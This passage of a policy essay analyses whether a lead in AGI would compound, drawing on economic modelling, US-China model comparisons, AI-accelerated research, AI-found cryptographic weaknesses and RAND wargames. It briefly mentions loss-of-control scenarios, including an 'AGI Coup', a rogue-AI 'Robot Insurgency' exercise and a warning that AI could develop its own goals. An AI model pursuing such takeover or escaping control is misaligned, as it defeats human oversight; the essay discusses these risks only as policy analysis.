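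The other two routes are open even when the follower copies well. Suppose *a* is −0.15, *b* and *c* are both −0.2, and β is 0.5. While hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if ρ is above 0.06, a low threshold, since Sytsma lets ρ be anything up to 1. But a hardware shortage soon limits deployment, and the lead then keeps growing only if μ is above about 0.046. Sytsma ties μ to the share of national income spent on AI infrastructure. On that reading, the threshold is about 4.6 percent of GDP, far above the few tenths of a percent spent worldwide on cloud infrastructure in 2025 but well below the 10 percent spent in a wartime effort.

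### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years, and the runs were divided equally among the four lengths of head start and between fast-moving and slow-moving capital. Sytsma's benchmark for extreme dominance was a leader with a hundred times the follower's income. The leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to get there from parity in 20 years.

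The table gives the percentage of runs with each result. Each range covers fast and slow capital.

| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24 | 34–38 | 39–46 |
| 6 months | 20–22 | 27–33 | 45–53 |
| 12 months | 20–21 | 23–34 | 46–57 |
| 24 months | 20–22 | 16–21 | 58–62 |

The lead fades in about a fifth of the runs, whether the leader has AGI to itself for three months or two years. This follows from the equations, in which the length of the head start doesn't affect any of the numbers that determine whether a gap closes. When the lead grows, a longer head start brings dominance sooner, so more runs reach the benchmark in time.

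In the middle column's runs, the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years, so these results are less alarming than they look.

The last column depends heavily on Sytsma's range for *a*, from −0.30 to 0.50. Every value is equally likely, so about five runs in eight assume self-improving AI from the start. Of roughly 2,500 such runs, 1,942 (nearly 80 percent) reached the hundredfold benchmark, compared with 82 of the other 1,500 or so (between 5 and 6 percent). Someone who accepted all the other ranges but thought self-improvement had only a 20 percent chance of being strong enough to outpace copying would expect a hundredfold gap in about 20 percent of runs instead of 51 percent. Sytsma does not present the shares as probabilities, and quoting them as probabilities would be misleading.

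Of the 82 runs that reached a hundredfold gap without self-improvement, 80 did so through reinvestment and two by learning from deployment. In a summary for RAND's Substack newsletter, Sytsma gives a median time to that gap of 14.5 years without self-improvement and about ten years with it, though some of the self-improving runs took only three.

The upper limit for *a* is perhaps the least reliable number in the model. Sytsma derives it from estimates that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. A fourfold speed-up gives about 0.5, assuming that half of software progress matters and a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. But that 0.5 is a difference between two growth rates, so it should add 0.5 to the gap every year, whatever the gap's size. In the equation, *a* multiplies the gap, so its effect grows with the gap. The two calculations agree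 only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If the underlying estimates are right, the model understates the effect of self-improvement when the gap is smaller than that and overstates it when the gap is larger.

Sytsma acknowledges that a follower might catch up faster as the gap widened, since there would be more to copy. The lead, which grows without limit in the model, would then level off at a very large size. The model also leaves out allies and other third parties, and it assumes that AGI can replace all human labour. It further assumes that AGI stays under control, which rules out scenarios like RAND's own AGI Coup. It tracks income but not military power.

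A further experiment tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger of two policies, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and restricts its access to advanced chips. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the policy at full strength prevented that gap in 93 percent of those without self-improvement but only 12 percent of those with it. Acting earlier would raise the 12 percent to about 25 percent.

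It is hard to see how a follower could restrict the leader's chips peacefully. If China were the follower, its most obvious way to restrict American chips would be to threaten Taiwan, as it does in Mushroom Cloud Computing. Under the model, a follower that believes leads compound therefore has a reason to act early, before anyone can be sure that they do.

### How far behind China is

Published tests measure only the first of the model's three gaps, the one in AI quality, and not the gaps in hardware or deployment. Sytsma points out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match American models in January 2025, it did so through efficiency, which did not narrow the hardware gap. China could also lead in deployment while its models lag, as those who stress diffusion expect. Still, people usually mean the quality gap when they ask who is winning.

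Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with current American models, but according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI thought it was closer to the older GPT-5, except in mathematics, and concluded that the gap was widening.

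By contrast, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up. NDTV reports that it put them four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the newest American models in front-end coding tests. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute as saying that China had caught up.

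The best American models still led Kimi K3 in cyber operations. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. They also asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. This difference matters more than the coding result for the argument that a first mover could cripple its rival's networks.

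The US lead over China in AI looks narrowest when expressed as a percentage difference in performance. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent.

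Measured gaps between models are hard to interpret. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7 percent, in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking of language models. The percentage means very little because Arena scores work much like chess ratings, which have an arbitrary zero point. On a chess scale, a 39-point lead means winning about 56 percent of the time. The models may be nearly interchangeable for writing emails even if one can do a task that the other can't.

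Lags in months are also hard to measure. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model rarely gets the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst has to compare it with the next model above or below, or fit smooth lines through both countries' results. Epoch AI's figures show how much the method can matter. It finds that open-weight models from any country have been four months behind closed ones since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points on its index. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's longer trend, and at that rate a gain of 8 points would take about seven months.

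Most of these estimates for late 2026 put Chinese models four to nine months behind. The newest is from 27 November. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models nine months behind. All of these comparisons use released models, so a company's best unreleased system could be further ahead.

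### Whether progress is speeding up

In the illustration with Arden and Brise, how much a six-month lag mattered depended on whether growth was accelerating. The best evidence on this comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

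If that estimate holds for the whole American frontier, a six-month lag now covers as much progress as a one-year lag did before. China could therefore have stayed the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability.

However, one doubling of the growth rate, based on two measurements, doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. AI might have sped up research only once, by a large amount. Growth would then be exponential again at a faster rate, and the ratio between leader and follower would settle at a new level. If progress instead followed the curve 1/(*T* − *t*), each doubling of the growth rate would take half as long as the one before. This doubling took about 21 months, counting from the middle of METR's earlier period, so the next would take ten or eleven. A second doubling by the autumn of 2027 would be good evidence that leads had started to compound.

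Epoch AI's index shows no such curve so far. It has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. But its points have no natural unit, so a straight line could represent either steady or accelerating gains in what AI can do.

There is also reason to expect the acceleration to run into limits. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues that writing several times as much code does not make a company's research progress several times as fast. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the other half of the work remains, so the research goes at most twice as fast. METR's estimate avoids this problem because it concerns how fast the models improve. But the bottleneck could still stop the next doubling, unless AI takes over the other half too.

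The estimate covers one company, but a lead compounds only if the leader's AI speeds up its research more than the follower's AI does. Nobody outside China has comparable evidence about Chinese laboratories. If both sides accelerate equally, the follower stays the same amount of time behind, and the capability gap widens because more progress happens in that time.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers accelerate. This secrecy was probably sensible, but it raises Sytsma's *a*, because a lesson about how to speed up AI research will spread more slowly than it would have when laboratories published such things.

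### Two laboratories and one discovery

A recent case gives some idea of how long one developer can keep a dangerous capability to itself. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

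The findings show that AI can produce a capability of interest to any intelligence agency without outsiders expecting it. A rival that watched only released models would have missed it. But Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had given a warning that July. It described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. A little over four months later, two companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on every day.

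The case also suggests that a developer may not hold such a capability alone for long. If one laboratory's model can find a weakness, a competitor a few months behind may soon have a model that can too. However, the statement doesn't include the dates of the two discoveries, so one company could have been first by a day or by several months. It also doesn't establish that the companies found the same weaknesses.

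Turning a cryptographic weakness into a weapon also takes further work. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green distinguishes the attack on HAWK from the attack on AES. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES attack only makes an existing method faster, and results of that kind are much harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. A government would want to be very sure of such a result before planning an operation around it.

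The victims can also respond by changing their encryption. Green, in a July passage quoted by Willison (2026), calls this the perfect time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already moving to new algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move to the first half of 2027. A code-breaking advantage disappears once everyone has switched, much as Richard Danzig expects of cyber tools. But a state that could exploit a weakness to read encrypted messages could also read those it had recorded years earlier. Changing algorithms would not protect those messages, so even a brief advantage could have lasting effects.

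This is weak evidence about rival states. Both companies are American, hire from the same pool of researchers, buy similar chips and build similar models, so it isn't surprising that they found similar things at about the same time. A Chinese laboratory with less computing power might need another six months, or might have got there already. The public would probably not know either way, because a state that found such a weakness would have strong reason to keep it secret and use it. The public cases come from developers who chose to disclose them instead of trying to extend a short lead.

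### The nuclear monopoly

For four years, the United States was the only country with a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb. It tested the first one in July 1945 and used two against Japan that August, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. The United States did not come to dominate the world in that time. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

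The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into a permanent lead, partly because the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. It had only about ten bombs in 1946, and bombers would have had to carry them deep into Soviet territory. A few prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while it still had no bomb, but the American government never adopted that policy. To make its lead permanent, it would have had to start another enormous war soon after the Second World War, against a recent ally.

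This supports the view that being first is not enough, and that a leader must also be willing to stop its rival from catching up. But it is only one case, and AGI differs from the bomb in ways that could make a lead either more or less durable. A lead in AGI might compound because the systems could help design better ones. American bombs could not do this, so four years was long enough for Soviet scientists to catch up, with help from spies. But a thief who copied an AGI could use it as soon as there were enough chips to run it, whereas the Soviet Union had to build a whole industry before it could use what its spies had stolen.

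The atomic bomb also had a much clearer threshold than AGI is likely to have. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days. The threshold was less clear for the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed nine months later if one counts its first device that used fusion, or three years later if one counts only its first device with the modern two-stage design.

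American officials overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month.

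## Whether China is racing to AGI

The Manhattan Project began as a race against a German atomic bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. The paper also cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in AI.

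The claim that China is racing to AGI combines three claims that need separate evidence: that Chinese companies want AGI, that the Chinese state is directing a race to it, and that the state would use a lead to dominate other countries. By late 2026, the evidence was strong for the first claim and mixed for the second. The third rested mostly on inference from how the Chinese state behaves in other matters.

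### What Chinese companies want

In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent four hours talking to investors during the company's first outside fundraising. A purported transcript began circulating on the Chinese internet in July. In the parts that The Low Down published, Liang discusses a roadmap to AGI and the gap in computing power between China and the United States. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relays a report on the transcript by the state-owned news outlet Yicai, which also highlighted that DeepSeek puts AGI before profit.

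Fortune (2026) notes that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. But TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported in May, two months before the leak, that Liang was telling investors AGI research would come before commercial products. He probably meant it, since he supplied 40 percent of the 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) that the company raised.

Other companies have similar goals. Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025 (CSET, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, 2025). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea".

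A company can want AGI without trying to reach it first. Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen experts for *How China Thinks About AI*, including the economist Martin Chorzempa, who takes the AGI ambitions of Chinese companies more seriously than most analysts do. Even he says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to deal with the hard problems of alignment and security, and plan to build on the results. A company with that plan benefits from having a competitor ahead of it. If American laboratories slowed down, it might slow down too, or it might end up in the lead without having prepared for the dangers.

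Chinese researchers also tend to expect human-level intelligence to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes. Americans more often expect a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. But Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human help. Still, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they have less reason than their American competitors to think that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

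### What the Chinese state wants

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He said they want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are working on everything from chips to applications (Chan, 2026).

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published the month before, describes Chinese developers as competing to make AI more efficient, get more people to use it, and build it into physical machines. It attributes this to the constraints on Chinese industry and Beijing's policy priorities. The constraints matter most for efficiency, because a company that can't buy enough advanced chips has to get more out of each one. Policy matters more for adoption, which the government has promoted heavily. Robotics fits both the constraints and the policy priorities, because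 China is short of chips but has an excellent supply chain for robots.

Official documents mostly fit this account. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 set targets for the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another of Thompson's interviewees, calls it China's biggest AI policy in recent years. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) cites a Politburo session of April 2025 at which the leadership called for AI to be "application-oriented". According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, a Tencent executive and the president of Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, broadly agreed with other panellists at Davos that China does not treat AI as a race centred on AGI. Yet Moonshot gives AGI as its own goal, so a company in China can evidently pursue AGI even though the national plan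 is about something else.

The best case that China is racing to AGI comes from the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. It starts with the 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. At a Politburo session in 2018, Xi Jinping defined frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power. From 2020, Beijing and several provinces wrote AGI into local programmes, and on the Foundation's reading, the AI+ plan turned it into national targets. The Foundation argues that the Communist Party wants breakthroughs so that it controls its own general intelligence, and wide use so that the technology earns money and keeps the public content. It says these aims reinforce each other. If that is right, the evidence that China wants AI in its factories is compatible with a race to AGI.

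Much of this case depends on how the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is translated, since it can also mean "general-purpose AI". Chan's newsletter, High Capacity, examines Beijing city government measures that use the term and finds ordinary support for computing, data, models and applications, with no mention of a radical transformation of society. The documents use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar writing for China-US Focus, describes a 2019 American executive order as part of a strategy for leadership "in the AGI domain", though the order was about AI in general. A count of Chinese documents that mention AGI may therefore show only that officials have adopted a fashionable term.

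China's support for robotics may also be partly an effort to reach AGI. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, find that Beijing expects "true AI dominance" to come from systems that can act on their own in the physical world. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* reports that China supports this work both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. An American analyst could take a subsidised robot factory as proof that China is ignoring AGI when some of the people running the factory think they are building AGI.

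State funding doesn't settle whether China is racing to AGI. The state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of financing for the AI industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites this announcement, along with a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. According to TMTPost, a state-backed chip fund was due to join DeepSeek's fundraising. These suggest that the government considers AI strategically important. But the bank's financing is for the AI industry as a whole, and $7 billion for DeepSeek is small next to the hundreds of billions that, according to The Wire China, the world's leading AI companies are investing to reach AGI.

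CNAS considers four interpretations of the evidence on China, finds that none is enough alone, and calls China's approach a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is still not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues agreed in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

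On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. If China's leaders take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, they might become more cautious, or they might decide that they can't let the United States reach AGI first. The article does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's view, not a change of policy.

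Xi has not behaved as though he finds an American lead intolerable. Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, in a question Rinehart recounts, said that if he were Xi and listened to the American laboratories, he would find even a narrow lead "nearly intolerable". Yet in September 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. A government that thought the next few months would decide the balance of power would probably have let them buy every chip they could get. But the order also makes sense as part of a longer race, in which China accepts a slower start so that its own chipmakers can grow.

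Most likely, the Chinese state supports AGI research as one bet among several and has not ordered anyone to get there first. That is still a form of competition. The Straits Times' *Xi Jinping's Plan to Beat America at AI* (2025) reports that China's leaders think they can outwit American money and utopianism. *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the international relations scholar Di Dongsheng, has a subtitle borrowed from Mao Zedong about encircling the cities from the countryside. Mao's forces built up their strength where the enemy was weak before trying to take its strongholds. Di expects the Chinese AI industry to be more resilient than the American one.

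### What American officials say about China

American officials usually describe the race with more certainty. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" in AI was that China would get ahead. Two days later, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described America as the superhero of the contest and China as the supervillain, and Senator Jim Banks called it a moral race. *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports all three statements. In them, the officials describe how bad it would be to lose, but they don't explain how they know that China is trying to reach AGI first.

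The same is true of some advice to Congress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. US intelligence agencies were more careful in their 2025 threat assessment, judging that China had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China could do that without AGI, by selling cheap models and robots to most of the world.

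Officials have better evidence that Chinese companies want to stay close to the frontier than that China is racing to AGI. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes how Chinese developers use unauthorised distillation of American models to get around their shortage of computing power. Distillation mainly helps a company catch up, because a company that only copies a model will have trouble surpassing it. In May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, worried about chip sales, said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge American technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it", according to an account published by Fudan University. His remark is about what China could do with the technology, not whether it is racing to AGI. Chip smuggling is no clearer as evidence of a race, since a company needs chips to serve its customers as well as to train a better model.

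Critics such as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh think the race is largely an American invention. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage arguing that many people who promote the idea of a race benefit from it through investment and lighter regulation. That is a good reason to ask them for evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The critics' description of China was also more accurate in 2024 than in late 2026, when several Chinese companies were openly pursuing AGI and self-improving AI.

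### Whether Beijing would use a lead to dominate others

China's 2019 defence white paper promises that the country will never seek hegemony, but this is weak evidence because any government would promise the same. The paper also says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". This reflects a real programme, since the armed forces want AI for drones, surveillance and faster decisions. But a military can want all of those without wanting AGI, and the white paper does not set out a plan to use AGI to dominate anyone.

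The Cairo Review argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. This makes a secret weapons programme inside DeepSeek less likely today, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if DeepSeek built AGI, because Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services when asked. The US government would also take a strong interest in a private company that had built AGI.

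Bessent goes further than most, claiming in Sheehan's paraphrase that a China with superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the United States in permanent subservience. Sheehan accepts that the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma but doubts this claim, which he says nuclear security experts have a hard time believing. He mostly doubts that China could do such a thing. The public evidence on whether it would want to is poor.

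DeepSeek gives its models away and, according to the reported transcript, will probably do the same with its best ones. This is an odd way to seek lasting dominance, since every rival gets the same tools. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they have learned because they think it may serve China's interests. But free models also spread Chinese technology, and the Jamestown Foundation expects Beijing to tie AGI to party rule and influence how other countries use what it exports. This would give Beijing influence abroad without the military domination Bessent fears.

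Americans have similar ambitions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes a definition of winning in which "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack". A Chinese official who read that would have as much reason to infer an American plan for domination as Mast has to infer a Chinese one.

China's record justifies some suspicion. It claims Taiwan, refuses to rule out taking it by force, and has pushed its claims in the South China Sea against weaker neighbours. If Beijing had a large lead in AI, it would probably use it in those disputes. But that would fall far short of subjugating the United States, and Chinese leaders may not have decided what they would do with a lead they don't have and may not expect.

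### Why the question is hard to settle

Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether China is racing to AGI. A small group of party leaders would make the most important decisions, and they publish little about their debates. A state-directed race might also leave few public traces until it was well under way.

Export controls make it hard to distinguish what Chinese companies want to build from what they are able to build. A company that trains a small, cheap model may prefer small models, or it may lack the chips for a large one, so the controls could make China look less interested in AGI than it is. When the US government allows more Nvidia chips into China, analysts can learn more about what companies want by watching whether they use the chips to serve more customers or to train much larger models.

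American analysts may also miss a Chinese AGI programme that depends on a million robots if they watch only for giant data centres. Qian suggests that each country expects AGI to come from what it already has, which is chips for the United States and manufacturing for China, so neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

Plans can also change quickly. Until the spring of 2026, DeepSeek had relied entirely on Liang's own wealth. *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) reports that alarm over the American model then led the company to raise outside money. A much larger American breakthrough could similarly alarm the Chinese government into changing its plans, so even an accurate report on Beijing's intentions might be out of date within six months.

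### Planning for what China can do

Because of these difficulties, many planners would say that China's capabilities matter more than its declared aims. A government can change its aims quickly, but it needs years to build data centres and train researchers. On this view, if China has the engineers, the electricity and models only months behind American ones, the United States should prepare for a race whether or not the Chinese government has ordered one.

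Remler (2026) makes this reply well in *Red Lines*, judging Chinese systems by the absolute danger they pose and counting at least seven Chinese developers of advanced models. A model that helps an attacker break into a power station is dangerous even if a better American model exists and even if its makers wanted only to sell a coding tool. Remler therefore wants policymakers to stop thinking mainly in terms of a race.

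This reasoning supports better cyber defences, tests of Chinese models and protection against theft more than it supports a faster American AGI programme. The best policy depends partly on China's intent, which is hard to observe. If China is following, the United States might lose little by pausing, and speeding up could prompt China to race. If China is already racing, a pause could lose the United States its lead.

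If Americans should judge China by what it could do, Chinese planners should judge the United States by the same standard, and American capabilities are greater. Each side would then treat the other as if it were racing, without evidence about its plans, which is how the security dilemma between Arden and Brise began.

### What would count as evidence

An observation helps show whether the Chinese state is directing a race only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is. Chip smuggling is about as likely either way, say 95 percent with a state-directed race and 90 percent without one, so discovering it raises the estimate only to 31 percent. A secret order giving one laboratory most of the country's best chips would be much more informative. If the analyst had a 40 percent chance of seeing such an order during a race,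 and a 2 percent chance of seeing something like it otherwise, seeing it would raise the estimate to about 90 percent.

If no order turned up, the estimate would fall to about 21 percent. But if Beijing could hide such an order so well that the analyst had only a 10 percent chance of finding it, the estimate would fall only to 28 percent. The lack of a visible Chinese Manhattan Project is therefore only weak evidence against a race, unless intelligence agencies have a good chance of finding one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the agencies monitor how much electricity data centres draw from the grid, how far smuggling offsets export controls, and what the most important researchers and organisations are doing.

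The table lists observations that would help to distinguish a state-directed race from a policy that puts wide use first.

| What to watch | Points to a state-directed race | Points to wide use first |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | The state takes them from many companies and gives them to one or two laboratories | Companies keep them and use most of them to serve customers |
| American chips on sale | Beijing lets laboratories buy all they can | Beijing keeps steering companies towards Chinese chips |
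| Leading researchers | They stop publishing and disappear into a state programme | They keep publishing and moving between companies |
| The best models | The state stops companies from releasing them | Companies keep giving them away |
| Official targets | Plans set dates for human-level or self-improving AI | Plans count users, robots and factories |
| After an American breakthrough | Emergency money goes to training larger models | Money goes to copying and using the new methods |

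On the separate question of domination, it would be more worrying if China's armed forces got the best models before anyone else, or if its diplomats began making demands backed by AI-enabled weapons. It would be mildly reassuring if China kept sharing models and safety research.

Even these observations can be misread. DeepSeek is considering a public offering in Shanghai in 2027, and new shareholders might object to giving its best model away. If DeepSeek stopped for that reason, an analyst in Washington could easily mistake the commercial decision for an order from the Chinese government.

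## Whether race scenarios change what decision-makers do

A mistaken belief about China does little harm unless a government acts on it. Race scenarios could affect policy if they persuade officials that a rival is racing for a lasting advantage, and if officials who believe this take more risks. There is some evidence that people who hold such beliefs make riskier choices, but hardly any that scenarios lead people to hold them.

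### The Two Moonshots exercise

The best evidence on beliefs comes from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants play the senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the US president on security. A facilitator playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group considers courses of action prepared by their staffs and recommends one to the president. Rich Girven of RAND writes that RAND held 52 two-hour sessions in a year, using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to 13 or 14 players per session.

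RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times and published the results in October 2025. The scenario begins with US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, the players learn that a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. The company wants direct support from the US government.

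The players therefore had to judge whether China could plausibly reach AGI in a year and whether the American company had already reached it. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims for itself. They also debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations. Some options they identified would give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

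Predd and colleagues report that the players' advice depended on what they thought AGI would do for the first country to have it. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Their beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

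Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

The players also debated how exactly a Chinese AGI would endanger the United States. The belief that a first-mover advantage would last did most to divide them, and they wanted the government to be able to check it quickly.

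### What the exercise cannot prove

All six groups heard that China had started a crash programme, so their answers don't show what they would have recommended if the intelligence reports had described China putting ordinary AI into its factories instead. RAND's main findings mention doubts about China's timeline, but not about whether the programme existed. In Girven's shorter description, China announces the programme, which would leave even less room for doubt than an intelligence report.

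RAND ran a sister exercise, Robot Insurgency, four times. It used the same format for a crisis about rogue AI. It is a poor comparison group because the two scenarios differ in much more than whether China is racing.

Participants' existing views on China could also explain the link between beliefs and advice. Suppose that 40 of 80 participants already favour a tough policy towards China (the hawks) and the other 40 don't (the doves). Of the hawks, 32 expect a first-mover advantage, compared with 8 of the doves. Suppose also that three quarters of the hawks and one quarter of the doves recommend an aggressive response, whatever they think about AGI. Then 26 of the 40 people who expect an advantage recommend an aggressive response (65 percent), compared with 14 of the 40 who don't (35 percent), even though the belief has no effect on what anyone recommends.

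In a RAND model of the race to AGI, states decide whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against perceived risks such as losing control of AGI or starting a war. The model assumes that these perceptions affect decisions, so it too leaves open whether race scenarios change what decision-makers do.

A better test would randomly assign players to different briefings. Every group would receive the same request from the American company, but some would hear of a Chinese moonshot, some of a Chinese policy that prioritized wide use of AI, and some of conflicting intelligence. The researchers would record each player's beliefs and recommendations before and after the session, and again six months later, since a two-hour meeting may not have much lasting effect.

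RAND also has a simulation called Breakwater, about U.S.-China instability and how beliefs about AGI affect risk-taking. The same kind of random assignment would help there. Burdette and Demelash's framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war could help researchers choose which beliefs to vary.

Girven describes the aim of RAND's Two Moonshots as "not prediction but preparedness", and RAND did not design it to measure persuasion. A planner can learn a lot from discovering that the government has no way to check a company's claim to have built AGI. The players risked nothing by recommending bold action, so real officials might be more cautious.

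Still, the exercises reach many people. RAND says it has run "hundreds of immersive simulations" for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence partly because they have no experience with it, and a vivid exercise gives them something like experience. Any effect might not show until a real crisis, when officials turn to a plan they have already discussed. Chorev and Predd expect that some ideas that look impractical or pointless today will later seem "urgent and self-evident". Those ideas could include a plan for talks with China as well as a crash programme.

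### A Manhattan Project for AGI

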